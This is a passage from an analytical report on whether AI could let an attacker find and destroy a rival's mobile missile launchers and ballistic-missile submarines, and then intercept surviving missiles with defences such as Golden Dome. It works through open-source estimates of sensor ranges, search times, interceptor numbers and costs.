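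### Does AI favour the hider?

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that Edward Geist helped to run at RAND in 2017, where participants disagreed about mobile launchers. A group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could track and target them. Another group disagreed, arguing that most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation. It included a specialist in generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect. Both AI and the fakes have improved enormously since then. Geist's 2023 book argues that AI may strengthen deception as much as detection, and Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to make it cheap to run hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for every real one.

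Geist also argues that some tracking problems are too hard for any computer, because there are so many ways to match what a sensor sees at one moment with what it sees at the next. If a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks five times, there are $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, ways to match the trucks in one picture to those in the next, and $(20!)^4$, or about $10^{73}$, ways to link them across all five. Computer scientists know no method that always finds the best set of links quickly.

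However, most of those matches are implausible. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so if satellites observe the area every ten seconds, the software can confuse only trucks that are within a few hundred metres of each other. Ordinary tracking programs handle such cases well. More frequent observations make tracking easier, and a rich attacker can pay for them.

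Deception is harder to overcome because it removes information. If ten matching trucks enter a covered tunnel and ten come out, no computer can tell from the pictures which one has the missile. If each truck then goes through another tunnel with nine new trucks, the attacker has 100 candidates to follow. Matching the trucks well enough would be hard, since AI is good at spotting small differences in weight, exhaust or the behaviour of escorts. A spy or a hacked dispatch computer could also reveal which truck has the missile. But the defender can save its best countermeasures for a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran note that if some countermeasures are not rehearsed in peacetime, the attacker can have little confidence that its algorithms will work, and would not have time to learn in the run-up to a nuclear war.

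### Launcher hunts in real wars

In 1991 Iraq fired about 88 Scud missiles, most of them at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from launchers that hid by day and moved at night. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against the launchers and related targets, and their crews reported destroying about 80 launchers, probably more than Iraq had. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Pilots saw the flame of a launch 42 times but managed to attack the launcher only eight times. The hunt did slow Iraq's fire, from about five missiles a day in the first ten days to fewer than two a day for the rest of the war. Fifteen years later, an American missile officer was still recommending regular training and exercises for the units responsible for fighting mobile missiles (Stanley 2006).

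Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. Within days its aircraft and drones were flying freely over western Iran and Tehran, so they could wait near suspected hiding places and attack launchers as they emerged. The Israeli military said that in twelve days it put about 200 launchers out of action, roughly half of Iran's force, and that Iran fired some 550 ballistic missiles in that time. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's launchers again. After about a month of bombing, American intelligence estimated that around half were still intact, according to press accounts, though some of those may have been stuck in tunnels with collapsed entrances.

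If an attacker destroyed half of China's mobile launchers, 66 would be left. The Iranian launchers were also easier targets than nuclear ones would be, because each had to come into the open repeatedly to keep firing and their crews had no reason to fire everything in the first hour. But the United States and Israel had to hit individual trucks with conventional weapons. A nuclear attacker could hit the whole area around a sighting, so it could destroy the kind of launcher that Israel's pilots saw and then lost.

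## Finding ballistic-missile submarines

Strategists usually regard ballistic-missile submarines at sea as the most survivable nuclear force. Satellites can photograph a truck on a road, but they cannot photograph a submarine a few hundred metres underwater. An attacker who destroyed every bomber on its runway and every mobile launcher in its garage would still face the submarines at sea.

Seawater absorbs radar waves almost immediately, and light fades within a few hundred metres even in clear water. Low-frequency sound travels much farther, but temperature layers and the seabed bend and scatter it. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that growing ship traffic is making the oceans noisier, and that submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

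### Detecting, tracking and destroying

Detecting a submarine can take a single moment, when a sensor picks up something that sounds like one. Tracking means keeping an estimate of its position for days or weeks without confusing it with other traffic. To destroy it, the attacker must then deliver a weapon before the boat has moved out of range. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern submarine within about 3.6 kilometres. Missile submarines move slowly to stay quiet, so a sighting of one stays useful for longer than a sighting of a truck. The table assumes 10 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction:

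| Age of the sighting when the weapon arrives | Distance moved | Area to cover | One-megaton weapons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 km | 9 km² | 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 km | 314 km² | 8 |
| 6 hours | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 275 |
| 1 day | 240 km | 181,000 km² | 4,400 |

A 100-kiloton warhead would cover only about a fifth of the area. An attacker would therefore have a real chance if it could locate each boat every hour, but not if it could do so only once a day.

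The attacker has to find and sink all the ballistic-missile submarines at nearly the same time. If it sank two of four and then went looking for the others, their crews might already have orders to fire.

### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

The United States once came close to meeting this standard. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so many of the boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get near their targets. The US Navy laid lines of underwater microphones there as part of a network called SOSUS. The microphones used the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave only a rough position, which aircraft and attack submarines (built to hunt ships and other submarines) then narrowed down.

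An attack submarine could then follow the Soviet boat for the rest of its patrol. Listening reveals only the direction of a sound, so the pursuer had to keep manoeuvring to work out the distance. American boats could do this because they were quieter than their targets and could move faster without being heard. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". His claim is a participant's recollection and was never tested in war.

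In the 1980s, longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy keep its submarines close to home in areas it could defend, known as bastions, where the water was often too shallow for the deep sound channel. The Americans responded by towing microphone arrays behind ships and, Pimpale writes, by tapping Soviet undersea communication cables. Quieter submarines then eroded the remaining American advantage. Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it against Russia or China (*Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025). He notes that the US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in total in 2022.

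James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from port. This would remove the need to search for them, but a missile submarine can expose its pursuer by leading it past friendly sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

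### What a search would take

If the attacker isn't already following the boats when a crisis starts, it has to search for them. Stefanick works through a case in which ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile boats in three million square kilometres of sea. He generously assumes that the attack submarines know which fifth of the area each boat is in, detect anything within 10 kilometres and never have a false alarm, and that the defender does nothing to stop them.

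At 10 kilometres an hour, the hunters would need 63 days to sweep the whole area. If the missile boats stayed still, that would find them all. Moving boats can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having found a particular boat after $t$ days is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/T}, \qquad T = 63 \text{ days}.$$

After about 180 days, the chance of having found each submarine reaches 95%, but the chance of having found all five is only 77%. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10%.

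AI could shorten the search by letting the hunters hear submarines from farther away, but search time falls only in proportion to detection range. If the range doubled to 20 kilometres, the search would still take three months. To have a 95% chance of finding each boat within a day, the hunters would have to detect submarines from almost 1,900 kilometres away.

The defender can search too. If its seabed sensors are twice as likely to detect a hunter on any given day as the hunter is to detect the missile boat, the defender will make the first detection about two times out of three. It can improve those odds by laying more sensors.

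### Sonar

Passive sonar listens for the noise a submarine makes. Chinese naval researchers estimated the ranges at which American systems would detect Chinese submarines passing through the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide. An array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at one to six kilometres, and SOSUS, a network of seabed hydrophones, would detect it at five to 63 kilometres. SOSUS would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres.

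These ranges depend heavily on background noise. In the Barents Sea, where Russian boats patrol, noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels per decade, a tenfold increase in power. If sound spreads equally in all directions, that cuts the range of a given sonar to about a third, and better software would have to make up this loss before it could extend the sonar's original range. Modelling in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) also suggests that sonar ranges are shrinking in most of the areas studied as the climate changes.

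Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a completely silent boat. Pimpale puts the range of the low-frequency version at 50 to 100 kilometres. At 100 kilometres, the ten hunters above would reach a 95% chance of finding each boat in about 19 days. But a submarine can hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect it, so it would have time to leave, and the defender would know where the hunters were. The range can be far shorter in shallow water. One study of a higher-frequency sonar in the Yellow Sea found a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres.

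Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, a gain he calls evolutionary. Stefanick reports that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics, but still get worse as the signal weakens. They also need training data, and although a navy has plenty of recordings from its own coastal waters, it has far fewer of a rival's quietest submarines.

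### Magnetic fields and neutrinos

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect this at about one kilometre. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it at six kilometres would require a detector 216 times as sensitive. Pimpale writes that China developed such a detector in 2017, using superconductors. Stefanick treats the six-kilometre range as a claim and points out that a more sensitive detector is also easier to fool with magnetic decoys. Even if the claim is true, the attacker would need to know roughly where the submarine was before using the device.

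Neutrinos would be much harder to hide. A submarine's reactor may emit $10^{18}$ of them every second, and nothing can shield them, but almost all of them also pass through any detector. Super-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector in Japan, uses 50,000 tonnes of water. By a rough calculation, one that size 10 kilometres from a submarine would register about two of its neutrinos a day, and the submarine could travel 240 kilometres in that time. Pimpale is more hopeful because a recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only three kilograms, and he thinks the method could eventually improve on current detectors ten-thousandfold. He also mentions a quantum effect that might make detectors far smaller still, but concedes that nobody knows whether it is physically possible.

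### Radar and lasers in orbit

Satellite methods matter most for finding American submarines, because a satellite can search without knowing roughly where to look. Radar does not reach a submerged submarine, but a moving submarine leaves a wake that can spread to the surface and change the pattern of waves. Pimpale considers detecting these changes by radar highly promising. The evidence supports this for fast submarines near the surface, but the technical literature is discouraging for deep, slow ones.

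The United States and the Soviet Union studied radar detection of submarine wakes intensively from the 1970s. A 2017 simulation by the Chinese researchers Peng Liu and Ya-Qiu Jin found that radar could identify a wake in suitable conditions, but that detection was much less likely if the submarine was slow or deep, the wind was strong, or the radar was far away relative to its own speed. Stefanick finds no evidence that a satellite could reliably detect deep, slow missile submarines without many false alarms. Governments classify their best results, so the public record does not rule out reliable detection.

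Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, can detect a stationary submarine. Pimpale says it works to a depth of 200 metres and that China is developing a version for 500 metres. The deeper figure is very hard to believe. If clear ocean water removes 3% of the light per metre, going from 200 to 500 metres would add 600 metres to the round trip and make the echo nearly 90 million times weaker. A stronger laser could not make up much of that. In one published model that Stefanick cites, a satellite needs about one joule per pulse to detect any light returning from the ocean, and five joules would approach the limit for eye safety. The Chinese scientists behind one such satellite, Guanlan, described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean", but designed it to measure the upper layers of the sea.

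Covering enough ocean is also a problem. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need about 2,000 laser pulses a second to hit a submarine three times as it passed over. Each beam would examine only one line of water. If the lines were 100 metres apart, close enough to cross most boats, one satellite would cover about 60,000 square kilometres a day. Checking 10 million square kilometres once a day would take about 165 satellites, even if they never passed over land, and checking it every hour would take about 4,000. Adding beams to each satellite would reduce the number needed, but each beam would require about two kilowatts of laser power.

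Clouds block lidar, and over the Taiwan Strait they cover 50% to nearly 80% of the sky. As with bases on land, an attacker could wait for a clear day, which might work against China if it had only one or two boats at sea. But if eight American boats each had clear sky overhead 30% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be under clear sky at once only about 1/15,000 of the time. Neither lidar nor radar can see through sea ice.

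### Underwater drones

Drones could carry sensors close to a submarine and follow it, but they run out of energy. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. That trip would take about 12 days, while submarines can stay submerged for months.

A drone following a submarine would have to hand over to another when its battery ran low, so there would need to be a drone nearby wherever the submarine went. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal each other over 10 kilometres, but the submarine could hear signals that loud. A grid with that spacing over 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. If AI made manufacturing far cheaper, a rich state might be able to afford that many, but the drones would still need a way to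 communicate without being detected.

Pimpale suggests powering the drones with small nuclear reactors for endurance and expects AI to make them autonomous enough. Stefanick replies that a drone with a reactor and the necessary sound-proofing would be nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

### Combining weak signals

Supporters of a "transparent ocean" usually expect AI to combine sonar, magnetic readings, satellite images and intercepted messages, none of which is good enough alone. This is difficult because submarines are so rare. Suppose ten boats are somewhere in 10 million squares of one square kilometre each, and a sensor raises an alarm 25% more often over a boat than over empty sea. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a square contains a submarine by 1.25. Starting from one in a million, it would take 62 independent alarms to reach even odds, all of them from the same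 moving boat. Real sensors are not fully independent, because a storm can interfere with several at once.

Better data would help find submarines far more than better reasoning would. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, which varies by system, a tracking program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power. Superintelligent AI would face the same limit unless it designed better sensors.

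### Three navies, three problems

Cote (2019) argues that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol areas | tens of millions of km² in the Atlantic and Pacific | about 3 million km², probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk | about 3 million km², probably in the South China, East China and Yellow Seas and the Bohai Gulf |
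| Noise | probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world | newest boats may be close to the American level | noisier, but improving |
| Main protection | distance and silence | aircraft, ships, mines, sensors and decoys near home | aircraft, ships, mines, sensors and decoys near home |

American boats are the hardest to find. If the same ten hunters had to search ten times the area, they would need about five years to have a 95% chance of finding each boat. China plans a five-layer network for tracking submarines in real time, according to Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, calls China's undersea build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. But Erickson (2026) judges that the United States still has a substantial qualitative advantage under water. Sensors near China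 also threaten the American attack submarines that would hunt Chinese missile boats more than they threaten American missile boats far out in the Pacific.

China's missile submarines are probably the most exposed of the three because they are noisier and the United States already knows roughly where they patrol. Russia's are quieter, but since Finland joined NATO, some of Russia's northern bases have been within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would also need its attack submarines to sink invasion ships and protect aircraft carriers, so it could spare few to follow missile submarines.

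### Twenty years, or a breakthrough

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that new sensors and drones are easier to use near home to defend one's own submarines than across an ocean against a rival's. Sanchez also thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely to materialise in the coming decades.

Others expect change much sooner. Asia Times reports that David Stupples, an engineering professor in London, thinks AI and networked sensors could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reply that this would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of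 data on the sounds of particular submarines.

Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough AI lead could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years. He accepts many of the physical limits Stefanick describes but expects one side to get many years ahead, while Stefanick assumes both sides' technology improves together. Faster research could produce better sensors and cheaper satellites, but it could not stop magnetic fields from weakening with distance or make seawater clearer. A rapid breakthrough would therefore probably have to come from a signal that nobody can yet use, such as neutrinos.

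Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, discussed whether AI could make the oceans transparent on ChinaTalk's March 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI*. He also admitted that he, like many nuclear specialists, is less able than an AI expert to judge what AI can do in his own field. Winter-Levy worries that AI experts seldom know much about nuclear weapons. Forecasts from either group therefore deserve some caution.

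Pimpale also argues that an attacker might not need to find every boat. A missing submarine's first launch would reveal its position, and weapons in orbit could strike it minutes later, when it had fired only one or two missiles. That seems optimistic. In a 1991 exercise, a Soviet submarine fired all 16 of its missiles in under four minutes, although most were dummies. If a missing boat could do the same in wartime, the attacker's missile defences would have to deal with all its missiles.

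## Intercepting the missiles that survive

A missile defence that stopped 90% of incoming warheads would do little against a full Russian attack, but after a first strike it would face only the warheads that had survived. Pimpale therefore thinks missile defence is what makes a first strike viable, since the attacker could miss a few launchers or a submarine and still succeed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls it doubtful that a first strike or a missile shield would succeed alone, but plausible that the two could succeed together.

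### Three chances to hit a missile

A long-range missile can be hit while its engines are burning, while its warheads coast through space, or while they fall through the air. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), co-chaired by Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, examines interception at all three stages for missiles fired from North Korea. Defending against Russia or China would probably be much harder, according to the study.

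The boost phase lasts three to five minutes. The missile is large, bright and slow at first, and a hit can stop all its warheads at once. But an interceptor based on land, at sea or on an aircraft usually has to launch within about 500 kilometres of the intercept point and less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. Some Russian and Chinese silos are so far inland that only interceptors in orbit could get close enough. A hit may also leave a warhead intact, which then falls short of its target and could explode in a third country.

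The midcourse phase, when the warheads coast through space, lasts 20 to 30 minutes. That gives the state trying to intercept them time for several attempts, but without air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacked state could release metal-coated balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, or hide each warhead inside a balloon. It could also explode a one-megaton warhead 400 kilometres up, which would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across. Radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

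The terminal phase lasts about 30 seconds, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), and air resistance strips away the light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors therefore have to be very fast and very close to whatever they protect. In the 1970s the United States built one called Sprint, which reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds, but its range was so short that a large city might have needed several batteries.

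### The 44 American interceptors

The United States has one system designed to protect its whole mainland from intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each is a large rocket that releases a kill vehicle, which steers itself into the warhead. China has no known nationwide defence, and Russia's long-range system protects only Moscow.

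Since 1999 the American interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests, or 55%. If four interceptors are fired at one warhead and each independently has a 55% chance of hitting it, the chance that at least one hits is $1 - 0.45^4$, or about 96%. At four per warhead, 44 interceptors can cover 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is about 63%.

The failures may not be independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a flaw that defeats every interceptor, and that any other misses are independent. With the average success rate still at 55%, the results look like this:

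| Interceptors per warhead | Warheads that 44 can cover | Chance of stopping one warhead, independent failures | Same, with a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 22 | 80% | 72% |
| 4 | 11 | 96% | 79% |
| 8 | 5 | 99.8% | 80% |

With a shared flaw, firing more interceptors never raises the chance of stopping a warhead above 80%, and there is a one in five chance that every warhead gets through. If the system mistakes a balloon for the warhead, for example, all four interceptors may fly at the balloon. The interceptors could also share a design or manufacturing fault, because the Pentagon put most of them in their silos before the design had passed an intercept test.

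The 55% may be too high for a real attack. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background, and only two of the 20 tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, disputed the physicists' conclusions when the first edition of their study appeared, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office says the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

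If the defence cannot tell a warhead from decoys, it has to fire four or five times at each object, so one warhead accompanied by ten convincing balloons would use up all 44 interceptors. Even without decoys, stopping the 12 warheads on one Chinese submarine would take 48 interceptors at four each, and stopping the 64 on a newer Russian one would take 256.

The Pentagon plans to add 21 new interceptors, each with several kill vehicles, around the end of the decade. Counting ten more for testing, they will cost more than half a billion dollars each. Pimpale expects AI to make interceptors so cheap that a country could deploy hundreds, each with tens of kill vehicles, and thinks it highly likely that they could stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each. If a country had 300 interceptors with 20 kill vehicles each, and used four kill vehicles per object, it could engage 1,500 objects. That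 would cover all 320 warheads and their decoys only if there were fewer than four decoys per warhead. With ten decoys per warhead, the country would need about 14,000 kill vehicles, compared with the 6,000 in this example.

### Why most orbital interceptors are out of range

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so it is near any launch site only briefly. To keep one nearby at all times, a country has to spread interceptors around much of the globe, and most of them are too far away to help when a missile is launched.

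The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), by Stein, Lewis and Lair, estimates how many a country would need, using a model that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. It amounts to

$$N = M \, \frac{4R^2 \sin L}{\left(r + v\,(t_b - t_r)\right)^2}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of missiles launched together, $R$ is the Earth's radius, $L$ is the highest latitude the interceptors have to cover, and $r$ is the radius of the area the missiles are launched from. The interceptor flies at speed $v$, the missile's engines burn for a time $t_b$, and $t_r$ is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. The fraction compares the area the constellation has to cover with the area one interceptor can reach.

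Suppose China launches all 110 missiles in its Hami silo field at once, their engines burn for 190 seconds, and interceptors leave after 30 seconds at four kilometres a second. Each interceptor can then reach about 640 kilometres, and only about one in 250 is close enough to any given missile. The table uses the same speed and delay:

| Missiles launched together | Time available to hit them | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Yearly cost of replacements |
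|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fast-burning missiles from North Korea (hypothetical) | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $5 billion |
| 110 from China's Hami field | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| 34 of Russia's new Sarmat missiles | 345 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2 billion |

The yearly costs are for replacing satellites, about a fifth of which would fall out of orbit or fail each year. The Russian case looks cheap mainly because it allows interceptors to hit a missile up to 100 seconds after its engines stop, by which time the missile would have released most of its warheads. The model also assumes that there is only one interceptor per missile, that interceptors reach full speed instantly, and that each costs $1.3 million before launch costs. Stein and colleagues call that price unlikely, because the kill vehicle alone on some of today's ground-based interceptors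 costs about $60 million.

The American Physical Society's physicists allow for the time an interceptor takes to speed up and require at least one to be in range at every moment. They find that stopping a single Hwasong-18, a North Korean solid-fuelled missile, would take at least 1,600 interceptors if the system fired almost automatically, and at least 3,600 if people had 30 seconds to decide. Stopping ten launched in quick succession would take 16,000 and 36,000 respectively. Within about 200 seconds, other interceptors move into the gaps left by those already used, so missiles launched further apart than that count as single launches. The older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for longer, and stopping one would take about 400 interceptors.

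### Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors

Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, so stopping ten launched from the same place takes 100,000. He puts the cost of launch at $100 a kilogram and the cost of each interceptor, which weighs about a tonne, at $100,000. The total is about $20 billion, which he thinks a superpower could easily afford.

The number is reasonable for one missing submarine. By the American Physical Society's figures, intercepting 16 solid-fuelled missiles launched almost together would require at least 25,600 interceptors, assuming no time is spent deciding whether to fire. Russian submarines patrol farther north than the North Korean launches the Society studied, so the constellation would have to cover about a third more of the Earth's surface. That still leaves enough interceptors to aim two at each missile. A second submarine firing from nearby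 would double the requirement. Pimpale considers mobile launchers less of a threat because each carries only one missile, but a Russian regiment has nine launchers, which could fire together if they survived.

Pimpale's price estimate is much more doubtful. At SpaceX's current Falcon 9 price of $4,200 a kilogram and $1.3 million per interceptor, the same constellation would cost about $550 billion, plus $110 billion a year for replacements. Pimpale's estimate is lower mostly because it assumes cheaper launches, which depend on SpaceX routinely reusing its Starship rocket. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, launching the constellation would take 1,000 flights, and maintaining it would take another 200 a year.

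Even at $20 billion, the defender would spend $2 billion for each missile it could stop in a salvo. The American Physical Society estimates that another missile would cost its rival about $20 million, a hundredth as much. But if a first strike could destroy 99 of every 100 missiles before launch, the rival would have to buy 100 missiles to add one that survived. That would cost $2 billion, the same amount the defender would spend to stop it. If the strike destroyed only 90%, the rival would need ten missiles, for $200 million, and could still outbuild the defence at a tenth of the defender's cost.

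The rival could also make its missiles burn faster. Cutting the burn time from 190 to 100 seconds in the Hami example would raise the number of interceptors needed nearly fivefold. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that a missile with one warhead could burn out in 100 seconds if its designers accepted a smaller payload.

The state under attack could also target the constellation. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended orbital interceptors at about a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the weapons in that study, and the attacker would try to destroy them in its first strike. But the attacker would need to find them all, and a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites at once.

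### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is trying to build such a system. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, soon renamed Golden Dome, to stop ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles. It is meant to combine interceptors in orbit with ground-based defences and missile-tracking satellites. *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports the programme, presents it as the boldest effort since President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, which was also supposed to have several layers.

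A second layer of defence helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If orbital interceptors stopped 80% of a Russian submarine's missiles during boost, and ground-based interceptors stopped 80% of the remaining warheads in midcourse, two or three of the submarine's 64 warheads would get through. But both layers might rely on the same tracking satellites and software, and debris from a missile hit during boost could confuse the midcourse defence.

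The orbital interceptors are still prototypes. The US Space Force signed 20 agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Awards $3.2 Billion To 12 Companies For Space-Based Interceptor Work*. In August 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said all 12 had passed the first of four tests, which covered designs and components (ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* lists all four). The companies must still build interceptors that can go into space, show that they work there, and connect them to the rest of Golden Dome before the government decides whether they are affordable enough to produce.

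ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that the Space Force wants to demonstrate the architecture by the end of 2026 and start flight tests in 2027. In a final test in 2029, the interceptors would have to detect and destroy a missile in flight, and purchases could begin in 2030. Pimpale's scenario begins in 2032, so a large constellation could be ready near the scenario's start only if testing and production went very smoothly.

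Work on sensors and software is further along. In July the government ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, 2026). The programme's first large-scale tests checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). In November, with the government running on a stopgap budget, the deputy director said money already committed was keeping the programme on track (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

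The programme's official cost is $185 billion. *Missing the Mark* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog that opposes the programme, cites estimates of $3.6 trillion over 20 years for an expansive version and more than $6 trillion for a robust layer of boost-phase interceptors alone. The figures differ so much largely because nobody has settled how many missiles the system should be able to stop.

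### What AI could improve

Faster decisions would reduce the number of orbital interceptors needed. Stein and colleagues find that cutting the delay before firing an interceptor from 45 seconds to 15 would shrink the constellation needed against the Hami field by about 30%, and by more than half against missiles that burn out in 100 seconds. People would have no real time to decide in 15 seconds, and an automated system might fire at a peaceful space launch. An attacker that had just struck Russia would worry less about this because it could treat anything rising from Russian territory as hostile.

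AI could also help the defence use fewer interceptors per warhead. Instead of firing four at once, the defence could fire one, check whether it had destroyed the warhead, and fire again only if necessary. If each shot has a 55% chance of success and the defence fires at most four, this uses an average of 1.7 interceptors per warhead, so 44 could cover about 25 warheads instead of 11. The United States has never tested its system this way, and its sensors probably could not reliably confirm that a warhead had been destroyed. AI could combine data from radars and satellites to judge the result sooner and predict where the next interceptor should go.

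Recognising decoys is harder. Until a few seconds before impact, a kill vehicle's sensors show the warhead and everything around it as points of light. Software might learn to tell them apart by how they flicker or tumble, especially if it could combine the sensor images with radar data. But the enemy can vary the shape, coating and spin of both the decoys and the warhead so that the warhead no longer stands out.

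AI would need data on the decoys that Russia and China would use, and both countries have strong reasons to hide them. American sensors might observe decoys that resemble warheads during flight tests, but the American Physical Society notes that engineers might be able to rely on hidden ground tests for balloons that conceal warheads. Simulations cannot easily replace the missing data. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Missile Defense Agency had built its own models of enemy missiles and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. An AI system trained on such models might become excellent at recognising decoys that neither country uses.

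A better sensor might get around this problem. Pimpale describes an idea from the Strategic Defense Initiative in which a laser pulse boils off a little of an object's surface. The recoil pushes a light balloon off course but hardly moves a heavy warhead. An enemy could defeat this with heavier decoys, but they would leave its missiles with less capacity for warheads. It would be difficult to build powerful enough lasers and put them within range. The United States has already tried a less demanding idea, using lasers on drones to track objects and tell them apart, and the Pentagon requested no money for it in its 2022 budget.

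### Iron Dome is a poor guide

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that Israel's success against rockets and missiles is not evidence that a national shield would work. Iron Dome, Israel's short-range system, was built to stop rockets that fly at about one kilometre a second, while intercontinental missile warheads travel at more than seven. Its interceptors also work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless.

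Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 is a closer comparison, though its missiles were also slower and carried conventional warheads. About 60 of the ballistic missiles did not malfunction, and the American Physical Society estimates that the defenders intercepted 60% to 80% of those. The damage was small, but the 12 to 24 missiles that got through could have destroyed a dozen or more cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

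### Ways around a missile shield

A surviving state could also use weapons that missile defences are not built to stop. Grego and her colleagues list several that Russia or China might use: nuclear-armed underwater drones, cruise missiles, short-range missiles fired from ships near the American coast, and warheads that travel partly in orbit. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. President Putin has suggested that Sarmat, a Russian intercontinental missile, can fly over the South Pole, avoiding most American radars and interceptors, which face north.

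Orbital interceptors would close some of these gaps. They could hit a Sarmat during its boost phase whichever way it was heading, and Pimpale points out that they could also hit hypersonic gliders in that phase, because ordinary rockets launch them. They would not work against torpedoes or low-flying cruise missiles. Stopping those would require coastal defences.

Torpedoes and cruise missiles are slow, but retaliation doesn't have to arrive within an hour. But they also have to survive the first strike. Russia's Poseidon torpedo needs a submarine or a launch site, and if Russia has only a few of either, an attacker that could find its missile submarines might find those too.

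*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that a state could smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory before a war. Interceptors could not stop a bomb already in a warehouse there, but the state would have to trust a few agents with the bomb for years, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent. To deter an attack, the state would also have to let the rival know that such bombs existed, and the rival would then search for them.

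## Cyber attack on nuclear command and on a rival's networks

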